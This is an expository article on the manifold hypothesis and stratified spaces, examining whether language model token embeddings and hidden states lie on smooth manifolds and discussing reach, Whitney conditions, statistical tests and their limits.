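# Stratified spaces and violations of the manifold hypothesis in language model embeddings

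## Token embeddings, hidden states and the manifold hypothesis

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that these points lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface of much lower dimension. Researchers first applied the idea to images and speech, and it now underlies many measurements of language models. A stratified space is a more general structure, built from manifold pieces that may differ in dimension.

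### From text to vectors

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is the list of all permitted tokens. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, describes its size as a compromise between being large enough to carry the meaning of the text and small enough to limit memory use and computation.

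Byte-pair encoding, which *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) describes formally, is a common way to build a vocabulary. It starts with the codes for single characters, then repeatedly finds a pair of neighboring symbols that occurs often in a large body of text and adds the merged pair as a new token. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several. GPT-2, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a token for "playground" and another for the fragment "aunder", as in "launder".

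The embedding matrix has one row for each token. This row is a vector called the token embedding, and training sets its entries along with the model's other weights. A token's embedding does not depend on context, so "bank" has the same row whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

GPT-2's token embedding matrix has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) reports 32,016 rows of 4,096 numbers for the open model Mistral 7B. The figures below for the current models Gemma 4, from Google, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, come from *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026).

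| Model | Tokens | Dimensions | Tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 768 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 | 262,144 | 5,376 | 49 |
| Kimi K3 | 163,840 | 7,168 | 23 |

The rows form a point cloud, a finite set of vectors treated as points in space. A grid with only two points along each axis of GPT-2's 768-dimensional space would need $2^{768}$ points, a number with 232 digits, so any vocabulary leaves almost all of its space empty. This emptiness is not evidence for a manifold, because it follows from the number of points and dimensions alone.

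Token embeddings are only the input to the model. A stack of layers then rewrites them, position by position. In the notation of Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, the vector at position $i$ starts as

$$h_i^{(0)} = e_{x_i} + p_i,$$

where $e_{x_i}$ is the embedding of the token at that position and $p_i$ encodes the position itself. Each layer adds two corrections to the vector it receives:

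$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \Delta_{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The attention step brings in context by taking a weighted average of vectors computed from the token's own position and, in GPT-type models, the positions before it. The weights depend on how well a "query" vector from the current position matches a "key" vector from each position being averaged. The feed-forward step applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that layer outputs for it. After the last layer, the model scores the hidden state against a vector for every item in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

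By this stage the two uses of "bank" have different vectors. The vectors have the same number of dimensions at every layer, which, as *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) notes, makes layers easier to compare. Hidden states can't be listed in full, because every token in every possible text has its own, so building a point cloud of them means choosing some text and sampling from it. *Less is More* (2025) draws sequences from a corpus, removes duplicates and then draws vectors from what remains. Unlike a cloud of token embeddings, which contains the full set, a cloud of hidden states is a sample, and its shape depends partly on the choice of text.

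### Manifold, dimension and reach

A manifold is a space in which every point has a neighborhood that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension. The surface of a sphere is one example. A small enough patch of it is almost flat, which is why a street map can be flat even though the Earth is round. More precisely, a continuous one-to-one function with a continuous inverse takes the neighborhood onto an open region of flat space. For a smooth manifold, the function and its inverse must also have derivatives.

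A manifold's dimension is the number of coordinates that such a patch needs. A sheet of paper, ignoring its thickness and edges, has dimension 2, even when it is rolled up in three-dimensional space. The surrounding space has its own dimension, called the ambient dimension, which is 3 for the rolled paper and 768 for GPT-2. A connected manifold has the same dimension at every point, and much of the argument over token embeddings is about whether they meet this requirement.

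Bending a manifold doesn't change its dimension but makes the dimension harder to measure, because most methods treat a small neighborhood as flat. The reach, which Herbert Federer introduced in 1959, limits how small the neighborhood has to be. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) defines it as the largest number $\tau$ such that every point closer than $\tau$ to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it.

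If a sheet has one sharp bend, a point just above the flat part has a single nearest point on the sheet, directly below it. The center of the bend is equally close to a whole arc of the sheet, so the reach cannot exceed the radius of the bend. If the bend tightens into a crease, the reach falls to zero. A flat plane has infinite reach, and a sphere of radius $R$ has reach $R$, because its center is equally far from every point on it.

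A sheet that nearly touches itself has a small reach, just as a sharply bent one does. If two parts of the sheet face each other a millimeter apart, a point halfway between them has two nearest points on the sheet, so the reach is at most half a millimeter however gently the sheet curves. According to *Lower bounds for the reach and applications* (2025), the reach of a compact smooth manifold is the smaller of its tightest radius of curvature and half the width of the narrowest gap between facing parts.

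Federer also found a formula for the reach in terms of pairs of points:

$$\frac{1}{\tau} = \sup_{a,b} \frac{2\,\mathrm{dist}(b, T_a)}{|a-b|^2},$$

where $T_a$ is the flat space tangent to the manifold at $a$. The fraction measures how far the surface has curved away from its tangent by the time it gets to $b$. On a circle of radius $R$ every pair gives $1/R$. On a less regular shape the worst pair decides, so one sharp spot is enough to give an otherwise gentle manifold a small reach.

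### Two forms of the hypothesis

Under the strong form of the manifold hypothesis, the points lie exactly on one smooth manifold. Mabrok adopts this form for hidden states and hypothesizes that, at each layer, every hidden state that any text could produce lies on a single smooth, compact, connected manifold of far lower dimension than the ambient space. Mabrok also places the token embeddings on the first of these manifolds.

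The weak form asks only that the points lie near a manifold of bounded dimension and curvature. Fefferman and colleagues make this precise. They consider the family $\mathcal{G}(d, V, \tau)$ of all $d$-dimensional manifolds inside a ball of radius 1 that have volume at most $V$ and reach at least $\tau$. The hypothesis holds, at error $\varepsilon$, if some member $\mathcal{M}$ of the family satisfies

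$$\int \mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{M})^2 \, dP(x) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $P$ is the probability distribution that produces the data. In words, the average squared distance from the data to the manifold is small. The bounds on volume and reach carry much of the content, since without them a long enough wriggling curve passes through all 50,257 of GPT-2's points with no error at all.

Other versions of the weak form drop those bounds. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, requires that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of hidden states lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a low-dimensional manifold. The remaining states may lie anywhere, whereas a mean squared distance penalizes far outliers heavily. The definition sets no limit on curvature or volume, so how much it excludes depends on limits a user would have to supply.

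Popular accounts often add a claim about meaning. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) describes meaningful utterances as points on a thin surface winding through a 768-dimensional space, and infers from the surface's smoothness that nearby points have similar meanings. This does not follow unless we also assume that meaning varies continuously along the surface. Smoothness is a property of the set of points, and two neighbors on a smooth surface can have unrelated meanings.

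### What researchers use it for

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, argue that many AI papers, perhaps most, tacitly assume the hypothesis. Estimates of intrinsic dimension, which assign a single dimension to a whole point cloud, rely on it most directly. Quemy notes that researchers use such estimates to judge how redundant a representation is and how large a subspace is worth training, and to compare models. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports values of about 20 to 25 for reasoning across subjects and model sizes, and interprets them as the dimension of a "core manifold".

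A low dimension estimate does not by itself establish that embeddings lie on a manifold. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) estimates the dimension at a token as the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variance among its 1,200 nearest neighbors. The estimates are low but differ from token to token, and the paper presents them as suggesting a lower-dimensional manifold. The variation fits that interpretation less well than the low values do, because a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. However, curvature, noise and the choice of 1,200 neighbors could each account for some of the variation.

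Maps of embeddings depend on the manifold hypothesis too. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) fits a manifold to high-dimensional data and plots the result, usually in two dimensions. Robinson, Dey and Chiang point out that it will fit a manifold to any data and raises no error when the data don't come from one. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) cautions that such maps can preserve neighborhoods while distorting the distances between clusters. It still defends a pragmatic use of geometry, because the vectors may have enough structure to approximate and exploit even though the strict assumption may fail globally.

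Geometric accounts of model behavior often don't require the full manifold hypothesis. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They averaged the hidden states for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The 150 averages traced a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of their variance. When they replaced the part of the hidden state in those six directions with the average for another count, the model's line breaks changed accordingly. This is good evidence that a one-dimensional manifold represents the character count, but it doesn't show whether the hidden states as a whole form a manifold. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) offer a theory of why single features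 might take this form, in which the angle between two vectors encodes the length of the shortest path between them along the feature's manifold.

Some methods use the manifold hypothesis to flag unusual hidden states. The distance from a hidden state to an unknown manifold cannot be computed, so *Mitigating Manifold Departure* instead scores the state against a bank of stored states. It labels the state "off-manifold" if the score exceeds a threshold that only a small fraction of normal states exceed. One can set such a threshold for any cloud of points, whether or not it lies near a manifold. The method may well detect unusual states, but this would not confirm that normal states lie near a manifold.

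Mabrok's paper is a recent example of how far the conclusions can go. Mabrok ran six open models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on passages from Wikipedia and collected about 1,800 hidden states per layer. An estimator that uses each point's two nearest neighbors gave dimensions that peaked at 19 to 22 in the middle layers, against ambient dimensions of 768 to 2,048. Mabrok reads these figures as the dimension of a manifold that takes up 1 to 3% of the available dimensions, and derives engineering advice from them:

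- LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by adding a correction of limited rank to its weight matrices, should need ranks of only about 20 to 30.
- The last layers, where the estimates fall again, could potentially lose 50 to 90% of their parameters with negligible loss of performance.
- A larger vocabulary buys little precision. The average squared error in replacing a hidden state with its nearest token falls no faster than $N^{-2/k}$, for $N$ tokens and a manifold of dimension $k$. At $k=50$, halving that bound takes about 33 million times as many tokens.

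The last item is very sensitive to the estimate, since at $k=20$ the same formula gives a factor of about 1,000. Mabrok did not prune or fine-tune any of the models to check the advice, so it depends entirely on whether the manifold exists and has the estimated dimension. Inferring rank from dimension is doubtful even if the manifold exists. The tangent directions of a curved surface vary from point to point, and together they can span far more dimensions than the surface has. For example, the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found has dimension 1 but needs six directions. Mabrok does give a way to detect a mistaken manifold assumption: if the estimated dimension changes significantly with neighborhood size, the points do not lie on a single well-defined manifold.

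In October 2024, Robinson, Dey and Sweet claimed that token embeddings form a stratified space, not a manifold. In 2025, Robinson, Dey and Chiang turned this claim into a statistical test of the neighborhood around each token.

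## Stratified spaces and singular points

Mathematicians developed stratified spaces to describe the solution sets of equations. Such a set can be smooth almost everywhere and still cross itself, come to a sharp point or change dimension. Goresky (2012) recounts in *Introduction to the Papers of R. Thom and J. Mather* how Hassler Whitney worked for decades on cutting these sets into smooth pieces. The pieces, called strata, are manifolds, and most of the theory concerns how they may meet.

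### Strata and the frontier condition

The standard definitions come from Mather (1970), in *Notes on Topological Stability*. A stratification divides a set $S$ into smooth manifolds that do not overlap, subject to two conditions:

- Local finiteness: every point of the surrounding space has a neighborhood that meets only finitely many strata.
- The frontier condition: the frontier of each stratum $X$ is a union of whole strata. The frontier is $(\overline{X} \setminus X) \cap S$, the points of $S$ that $X$ comes arbitrarily close to but does not contain.

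The frontier condition rules out some ways of dividing two crossing lines into strata. Suppose the horizontal line is one stratum, and the upper and lower halves of the vertical line are two more. All three are smooth and none overlap, but the frontier of the upper half is the crossing point, which is only part of the horizontal line. The crossing point therefore has to be its own stratum, and *Intrinsic Stratifications of Analytic Varieties* (2014) divides the figure into that point and four open half-lines.

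A singular point is one that has no neighborhood resembling flat space. In a well-behaved stratified space its neighborhood resembles a cone instead. Achar (2007), in *Goresky–MacPherson Stratifications and Perversities*, states this exactly. A point on a lower stratum of dimension $k$ has a neighborhood $U$ with

$$U \cong \mathbb{R}^k \times C(L), \qquad C(L) = \frac{L \times [0,\infty)}{L \times \{0\}},$$

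where $\cong$ is the same continuous, reversible match as in the definition of a manifold. The factor $\mathbb{R}^k$ covers the directions along the stratum. The cone $C(L)$ covers the directions leading off it, with one ray from a common tip for each point of $L$. The set $L$, known as the link, is itself a stratified space of lower dimension.

For the crossing lines, $k=0$ and the link is four points, so the cone is four rays from one tip. A link of two points gives two rays that meet at the tip and form a line. Topologically, such a point has a flat neighborhood, whatever stratum it belongs to.

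### Whitney's conditions

The frontier condition still allows one stratum to approach another in a wild way. In 1965 Whitney proposed two further conditions. They apply to a stratum $Y$ in the frontier of a stratum $X$, at each point $y$ of $Y$:

- Condition A: if the tangent spaces of $X$ settle down to a limit as we approach $y$ through $X$, that limit contains the tangent space of $Y$ at $y$.
- Condition B: take points $x_i$ in $X$ and $y_i$ in $Y$ that both converge to $y$. If the lines joining $x_i$ to $y_i$ settle down to a limit, and the tangent spaces of $X$ at $x_i$ do too, the limiting line lies inside the limiting tangent space.

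Roughly, near $Y$ the stratum $X$ must extend both along $Y$ and directly away from it. Mather showed that B implies A and that, under B, a stratum has a higher dimension than the strata in its frontier.

A spiral that winds into the origin at a constant angle to the radius fails condition B. The line from the origin to a point on the spiral makes the same angle with the tangent at every distance, so the two never line up. The conditions still allow some odd cases, such as Thom's spiral $r = e^{-\theta^2}$, which Goresky cites. It circles the origin infinitely many times but satisfies both conditions, because its tangent turns toward the origin as it winds in.

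Whitney's conditions can also be used to find points that need a stratum of their own. Gunnells (2003), in *Stratified Spaces TWIGS*, gives the example of the Whitney cusp, the surface $y^2 = x^2(x + z^2)$. It is smooth except along the $z$-axis, but dividing it into the axis and the rest of the surface violates Condition B at the origin. A slice across the axis looks like a small X everywhere except at the origin, where it looks like a V. Making the origin a third stratum repairs the failure.

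Under Whitney's conditions, the space looks the same near every point of a connected stratum. Mather proved for closed sets that a continuous, reversible map of the whole surrounding space can carry any point on such a stratum to any other while preserving every stratum. This map cannot always be smooth. Goresky describes an example of Whitney's in which four sheets meet along a line and one gradually turns relative to the other three. A smooth map would act linearly on the directions of the four sheets, and a linear map of the plane that fixes three lines through the origin fixes every line through it, so the map could not turn the fourth sheet while keeping the other three in place.

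### Crossings, lollipops, cusps and books

The crossing point of two lines is singular because removing it cuts its neighborhood into four pieces, whereas removing a point from a single line leaves two. All four branches have dimension 1. A ball of radius $r$ contains a length of $4r$ around the crossing and $2r around an ordinary point, but both lengths double when the radius doubles. A dimension estimate based on this growth rate is therefore 1 at the crossing too, so it does not detect the singularity.

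The dimension does change in the "lollipop", a sphere with a stick attached. Its four strata are the sphere without the attachment point, the stick without its ends, the attachment point, and the free end of the stick. Every neighborhood of the attachment point contains both points with two-dimensional surroundings and points with one-dimensional surroundings, so no neighborhood of it can match flat space of a single dimension. The link of the attachment point is a circle plus a separate point, and the cone over this link is a disc with a ray coming out of its center.

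A single polynomial equation can define a lollipop-like shape. The Whitney umbrella, $x_3^2 = x_1 x_2^2$, consists of two sheets that cross along a half-line where $x_1$ is positive. Where $x_1$ is negative, the only real solutions have $x_2 = x_3 = 0$, and they form a one-dimensional handle.

A cusp is a sharp tip where two branches of a curve arrive in the same direction, as in $y^2 = x^3$. Topologically it is an ordinary line, because $t \mapsto (t^2, t^3)$ matches it continuously with the number line, and its link is two points. But it is not smooth. A point just inside the tip, midway between the branches, has two equally close nearest points on the curve, one on each branch. Such points exist arbitrarily close to the tip, so the reach is zero. Whether a cusp counts as singular therefore depends on whether "looks like flat space" requires smoothness.

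Robinson, Dey and Chiang identify possible cusps in Mistral 7B at the tokens "ember" and "P", based on a plot that reduces 4,096 dimensions to three. They also identify possible pinch points, where the space narrows to a point and widens again. The plot is weak evidence for either, because a projection can create singular points. For example, the space curve $(t, t^2, t^3)$ is smooth, but projecting it along the first axis gives the cusp $y^2 = x^3$.

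A book consists of several half-planes, its pages, that share one edge, its spine. The link of a point on the spine has one point per page, so a neighborhood is a line times a cone on that many points.

- With one page, the spine is the edge of a half-plane.
- With two pages, the book is topologically a plane. If the pages meet at an angle, the spine is a crease, which only a test of smoothness can find.
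- With three or more pages, the spine is topologically singular. Removing it from a small neighborhood leaves one piece per page, while cutting a disc from side to side leaves only two.

The book has dimension 2 at every point, however many pages it has.

### Spaces that are easy to confuse with these

A closed disc is a manifold with boundary, but it is not a manifold in the strict sense used so far, because a point on its rim has a neighborhood like half of a plane. Gunnells counts it as a stratified space, with the rim as one stratum and the interior as the other. The disc departs only mildly from a strict manifold, because its dimension is 2 at rim points as well. A small ball around a rim point covers about half the usual area, but that area still grows as $r^2$.

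A space can also consist of manifolds of different dimensions that don't touch, such as a sphere and a circle. Every point then has a neighborhood that looks like flat space, so no point is singular. Lê and Massey (2005), in *Notes on Singularities*, let the dimension in their definition of a manifold depend on the point, so the sphere and circle together count as a manifold. Other authors require the dimension to be the same at every point.

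A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, even under the looser definition. Brouwer proved that no continuous map with a continuous inverse can match nonempty open regions of flat spaces of different dimensions, so each point has only one dimension. All points close enough to it share that dimension. The points of each dimension therefore form an open set, and these sets don't overlap and together make up the manifold. A connected space cannot split into two or more nonempty open sets that don't overlap, so only one dimension occurs.

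A smooth manifold can also bend so sharply that it resembles a singular space. Replacing the corner of a V with an arc of radius 0.001 gives a smooth curve, but we cannot distinguish it from the V using a sample with gaps much wider than 0.001.

A fiber bundle locally splits into a base manifold and a fiber. For example, a long strip of paper splits into its length, the base, and its width, the fiber. Robinson, Dey and Chiang use bundles to model data in which the base carries a signal and the fiber carries noise, although they note that bundles can arise without noise. Formally, they require a smooth map $p: T \to S$ that reaches every point of $S$ and whose matrix of derivatives has rank $\dim S$ everywhere. $T$ is a manifold that may have a boundary, so its dimension is constant. Bundles are therefore a modest extension of manifolds and exclude the lollipop.

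Robinson and colleagues call this a fiber bundle for brevity, but the usual definition also requires neighboring fibers to have the same shape, which the rank condition alone does not ensure. For example, if we remove one point from a plane and project the rest onto the horizontal axis, the rank is 1 everywhere, but the vertical line that contained the missing point is in two pieces. Their example of a space that is not a bundle is a line that widens into a strip. The fiber is a point along the line and an interval along the strip, so its dimension changes from 0 to 1.

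### Scale and noise

The strip of paper has dimension 2 at every point, but from a distance it looks like a line. A disc of radius $r$ centered on the midline of a strip of width $w$ covers an area of

$$A(r) = \pi r^2 \quad \text{for } r \le w/2, \qquad A(r) \approx 2wr \quad \text{for } r \gg w.$$

On the strip, doubling a small radius multiplies the enclosed area by four, as in a plane, while doubling a large one multiplies it by two, as on a line. The dimension measured from this growth falls from 2 to 1, although the space itself doesn't change. The effect doesn't depend on the strip's edges, because the surface of a long thin pipe has no boundary along its length and also looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from far away. The change occurs at radii larger than the reach, which for a pipe is its radius.

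Limited resolution similarly makes singular points hard to distinguish from smooth ones. *From Samples to Persistent Stratified Homotopy Types* (Mäder and Waas, 2022) considers the curves $x_1^4 - x_1^2 + x_2^2 = s$. At $s=0$ the curve is a figure eight with one singular point. For small nonzero $s$ the curve is smooth, and it gets arbitrarily close to the figure eight as $s$ shrinks, so data of finite precision cannot rule out a smooth curve.

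Mäder and Waas also sampled points around the figure eight and tried to locate its crossing. Their method magnifies the neighborhood of each point and checks how closely it resembles a straight line. At a magnification of 3, it flagged five separate regions, because strongly curved stretches also failed the check. At a magnification of 6 and with a good enough sample, it flagged only the area around the crossing. Higher magnifications shrank this area but, with a coarser sample, also produced false alarms far from the crossing. Their convergence theorem requires the sampling error to shrink faster than the magnification grows.

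Noise sets a lower limit on the useful scales. Martinez, Tang and Lin (2026), in *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning*, model each observation as a point on a stratified space plus Gaussian noise in every direction. The noisy distribution therefore has positive density throughout the ambient space. At scales well below the noise, it has the full ambient dimension and no singular points, even if the stratified space has some. Strata can be detected only at scales larger than the noise and smaller than the distances over which they bend or meet.

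### Three separate claims

"Not a manifold", "dimension varies" and "is a stratified space" are different claims, though papers on language models often treat them as one finding. The examples below show how they differ. The last example is the Cantor set, which is what remains of a line segment after deleting its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever.

| Space | Manifold | Same dimension everywhere | Stratified space |
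|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sphere and separate circle | Yes, in the looser sense | No | Yes |
| Two crossing lines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three-page book | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lollipop | No | No | Yes |
| Cantor set | No | Yes | No |

Varying dimension refutes the usual manifold hypothesis, but it does not by itself imply singular points. Robinson, Dey and Chiang infer that none of the four models' token embeddings form a manifold globally, because the local dimension varies. They also argue that tokens with an estimated dimension of 0 are isolated, which would make the space disconnected. If so, some of the variation could be between smooth components, and only variation within a component would point to singularities.

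Estimated dimension can also vary when the true dimension does not. Robinson, Dey and Sweet treat a "knee", an abrupt change in the growth rate around a token, as a clear sign that the space is not a manifold. But a thin pipe, which is a manifold, also produces a knee. The 2025 paper corrects for this by counting only changes at radii below the reach, which had to be estimated by inspecting plots.

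Calling a space "stratified" rules out little, because every manifold is already a stratified space with one stratum. Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, applied the same approach to a transformer trained to collect coins in a video game. They concluded that a stratified space was the most reasonable substitute for a manifold or bundle. They also proved that any curve of log volume against log radius can occur at a point in some stratified space if it consists of finitely many rising segments with whole-number slopes, followed by a flat one. A growth curve of this kind can therefore count against a manifold or a bundle, but not against a stratified space.

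Definitions of a stratified space also vary. Martinez and colleagues define it as a union of compact manifolds without boundary, and its singular points as the places where these manifolds intersect. Two circles that cross twice have two strata under this definition, but six under Mather's conditions (four arcs and two points). The definition also excludes the lollipop, because the end of the stick is a boundary. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) adopts a "stratified-manifold" view, in which the embeddings in each small neighborhood lie near one manifold or a small union of manifolds. It then assumes that a single smooth manifold approximates the data in every sufficiently small neighborhood, which leaves little room for singular points.

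Later papers differ in how much they infer. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) lists the rejected manifold hypothesis, the varying dimension and the stratified structure as established results. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) calls the observations only "compatible with" samples from a stratified set, which is closer to what the tests can support. Robinson, Dey and Chiang caution that rejecting their null hypothesis does not identify an alternative. Positive evidence for a stratified space would require identifying the strata, establishing which ones lie in the frontiers of others, and checking that the surroundings stay the same along each one.

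## Whether a finite vocabulary can violate the manifold hypothesis

Tests of the manifold hypothesis on token embeddings use a finite set of points, one per token. A finite set has no curvature, corners or crossings of its own, so it isn't obvious how it could be evidence against an underlying smooth surface.

### The objection

The objection has three premises:

- A vocabulary is finite, so its token embeddings form a finite set.
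- Every finite set is a manifold of dimension 0. Around each token we can draw a ball too small to contain any other, and the single point inside it matches flat space of dimension 0.
- Every finite set also lies on a smooth curve. Berenfeld and Hoffmann (2019), in *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold*, illustrate this with a scatter of points in the plane and two different smooth curves through all of them. They note that infinitely many manifolds pass through any finite cloud.

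The argument is sound, so no vocabulary can refute the bare claim that its embeddings form a manifold or lie on one.

A finite set is automatically a manifold, which is awkward for both sides of the debate. Robinson and colleagues see no prior reason to expect the "token subspace" to be a manifold. They say the embedding matrix defines this subspace by fixing where the tokens are. Taken literally, the subspace is then just the finite set of tokens, so their argument needs a larger space from which the tokens come.

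Mabrok's hypothesis holds for the token embeddings of any finite vocabulary, because a smooth closed curve can pass through all of them, and such a curve is a compact, connected manifold of low dimension. Mabrok describes the negative findings on token embeddings as complementary to a manifold in the later layers. But those findings are compatible with the hypothesis even for the token embeddings, because Mabrok sets no limit on curvature, while Robinson and colleagues test for a manifold with a given reach.

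### How bounds give the claim content

Freeborn (2024) points out in *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* that a curve through every data point captures none of the structure we want to learn. Methods for fitting manifolds therefore constrain smoothness. Some penalize rough surfaces, and others allow only manifolds whose reach exceeds a set limit.

Requiring a minimum reach can rule out some of the manifolds that contain a finite set of points. For example, 10,000 points in a flat 100-by-100 grid, with neighboring points 0.01 apart, form a zero-dimensional manifold with a reach of 0.005, half the smallest gap. A curve that sweeps back and forth along the rows also has a reach of at most 0.005, because the rows are 0.01 apart. A surface that is flat around the grid contains all the points and can have a much larger reach.

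Suppose we now require a reach of at least 0.01. This excludes the zero-dimensional manifold, the sweeping curve and every other curve through the grid, however it winds through the surrounding space. On a manifold of reach $\tau$, two points a distance $s < 2\tau$ apart have a path between them, along the manifold, no longer than

$$2\tau \arcsin\!\left(\frac{s}{2\tau}\right).$$

With $\tau = s = 0.01$, this is about 0.0105. The four nearest neighbors of an interior grid point would all lie between 0.01 and 0.0105 from it along the curve. A curve leaves a point in only two directions, so at least two neighbors would lie on the same side, less than 0.0005 apart along the curve. This is impossible because any two of these neighbors are at least 0.014 apart in space. So some finite sets of points cannot lie on any curve that satisfies the limit on reach.

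The volume of a zero-dimensional manifold is its number of points, so a limit on volume below 50,257 rules out the trivial reading in which GPT-2's vocabulary is itself a zero-dimensional manifold. For curves, volume means length, and a curve through $N$ points that are all at least $s$ apart must be at least $(N-1)s$ long. If GPT-2's tokens were all at least 0.1 apart, the curve would be over 5,000 long. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, the limit on volume can matter more than the limit on reach, because a curve has plenty of room to bend gently between distant points.

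The bounds on dimension, volume and reach have to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Freeborn states the hypothesis for a fixed dataset as the existence of a good fit "for some choice of" these three quantities. Taken literally, this holds for every finite dataset, since a smooth closed curve through all its points has finite length and positive reach.

Sensible bounds are easier to find for artificial data. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) generates dense, regular grids of data from a few known parameters, then estimates curvature and reach from the differences between neighboring grid points. We can't do this for a vocabulary because we can't generate a new token halfway between two existing ones.

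Berenfeld and Hoffmann prove that some lower bound on reach is necessary to recover the dimension of an unknown manifold from a sample. According to *A varifold-type estimation for data sampled on a rectifiable set* (2025), such a bound is necessary for results that must hold at each point, but for weaker kinds of convergence it is enough to control the size of the set where the shape behaves badly. A hypothesis that allows a few singular points, where the reach is zero, could therefore still be testable.

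### The theorem of Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan

Fefferman and colleagues turned the bounded hypothesis into a formal test. A user chooses a dimension $d$, a maximum volume $V$, a minimum reach $\tau$, a mean squared error $\varepsilon$ and a tolerated probability of mistakes $\delta$. The algorithm takes independent random draws from a distribution on a ball of radius 1 and returns one of two answers:

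- Yes: some $d$-dimensional manifold with volume at most $CV$ and reach at least $\tau/C$ has a mean squared distance of at most $C\varepsilon$ from the data.
- No: no $d$-dimensional manifold with volume at most $V/C$ and reach at least $C\tau$ has a mean squared distance of at most $\varepsilon/C$.

The answer is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$. Both statements can be true at once, and the algorithm may then return either. The constant $C$ depends only on $d$, and the number of draws needed does not depend on the ambient dimension.

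The paper gives no value for $C$, so a user cannot tell which manifolds a "no" rules out. Suppose we ask about $V=100$, $\tau=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. If $C$ were 5, a "no" would rule out only manifolds with volume up to 20, reach of at least 0.5 and error up to 0.002. If $C$ were larger, it would rule out fewer. Robinson and colleagues say the missing constants make the test impossible to use in practice, and they offer their own test as a replacement.

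Supplying the constants would not have been enough, however. The number of draws required is of the order of

$$n = \frac{N_p \ln^4(N_p/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_p = V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^d} + \frac{1}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{d/2}}\right).$$

With every omitted constant set to 1, testing for a surface of area at most 1 and reach at least 0.1, at an error of 0.01, takes about 200 billion draws. Testing for a 20-dimensional manifold with the same limits takes about $3 \times 10^{41}$. These are worst-case guarantees, and a practical method might need far less data. But both numbers are far larger than any vocabulary, so the theorem provides no guarantee for token embeddings.

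Fefferman and colleagues also pose the question for $N$ given points, averaging over the points instead of over a distribution. This version suits a complete vocabulary better because it needs no sampling, but the computation is still infeasible. The algorithm covers a candidate manifold with small cylinders, fits a smooth piece inside each one and patches the pieces together, repeating this for an enormous number of cylinder arrangements. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, with the same limits on the surface and constants set to 1, the bound on the number of arithmetic operations is about $10^{76{,}800}$.

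### What population a p-value refers to

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. It therefore requires a random process that could have produced other data. Robinson and colleagues assume such a process in their main theorem, where the tokens' distribution comes from a volume form, a smooth measure of volume on an underlying space. But the embedding matrix contains all of GPT-2's tokens, and byte-pair encoding selected them by a fixed rule.

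The population could be the set of tokens that the tokenizer might have included if it had run for longer or on different text. These tokens have no vectors in the trained model. Giving them vectors would require retraining with a new vocabulary, which would also change the existing tokens' vectors. The tokens also wouldn't be independent draws, since byte-pair encoding builds each new token by merging two earlier ones.

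We could instead define the population as the models we would get by training the same model many times from different random starting points. A researcher could actually sample from this population. But each run yields a whole embedding matrix whose rows were trained together, so one copy of GPT-2 is a single observation. We can learn little from the number of rows about how much the geometry would vary between runs.

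A third population is tokens drawn at random from text. Its distribution consists of 50,257 points, each weighted by how often the token occurs. The fit could then be good for common tokens and poor for rare ones, whereas an unweighted average counts "the" and an obscure word fragment equally. In either case, we know all the vectors, so we would only need to estimate the frequencies.

The remaining option is an imaginary population, in which the tokens are independent draws from a smooth distribution on an underlying surface. Statisticians often use such models for complete data, and the p-value then measures how surprising the observed arrangement would be under the model. But a rejection is evidence against the whole model, including its assumptions about how the tokens are scattered. For example, if the density of tokens on a flat plane is proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the distance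 from a given token, the number of tokens within $r$ grows in proportion to $r$, as it would on a line, although the plane is smooth and has dimension 2.

*Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) relaxes the independence assumption. Apart from noise, the data vectors in its model are exchangeable (their order doesn't matter) but dependent, because they share the same random functions. This is closer to an embedding matrix, whose rows come from one training run. But each vector still depends on a hidden position drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so the population question now applies to those positions and remains unsettled.

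### Hidden states and the discreteness of text

There are far more hidden states than tokens. GPT-2 accepts texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so there are about $10^{4{,}814}$ possible texts. That number is still finite, so the argument about smooth curves applies to hidden states too.

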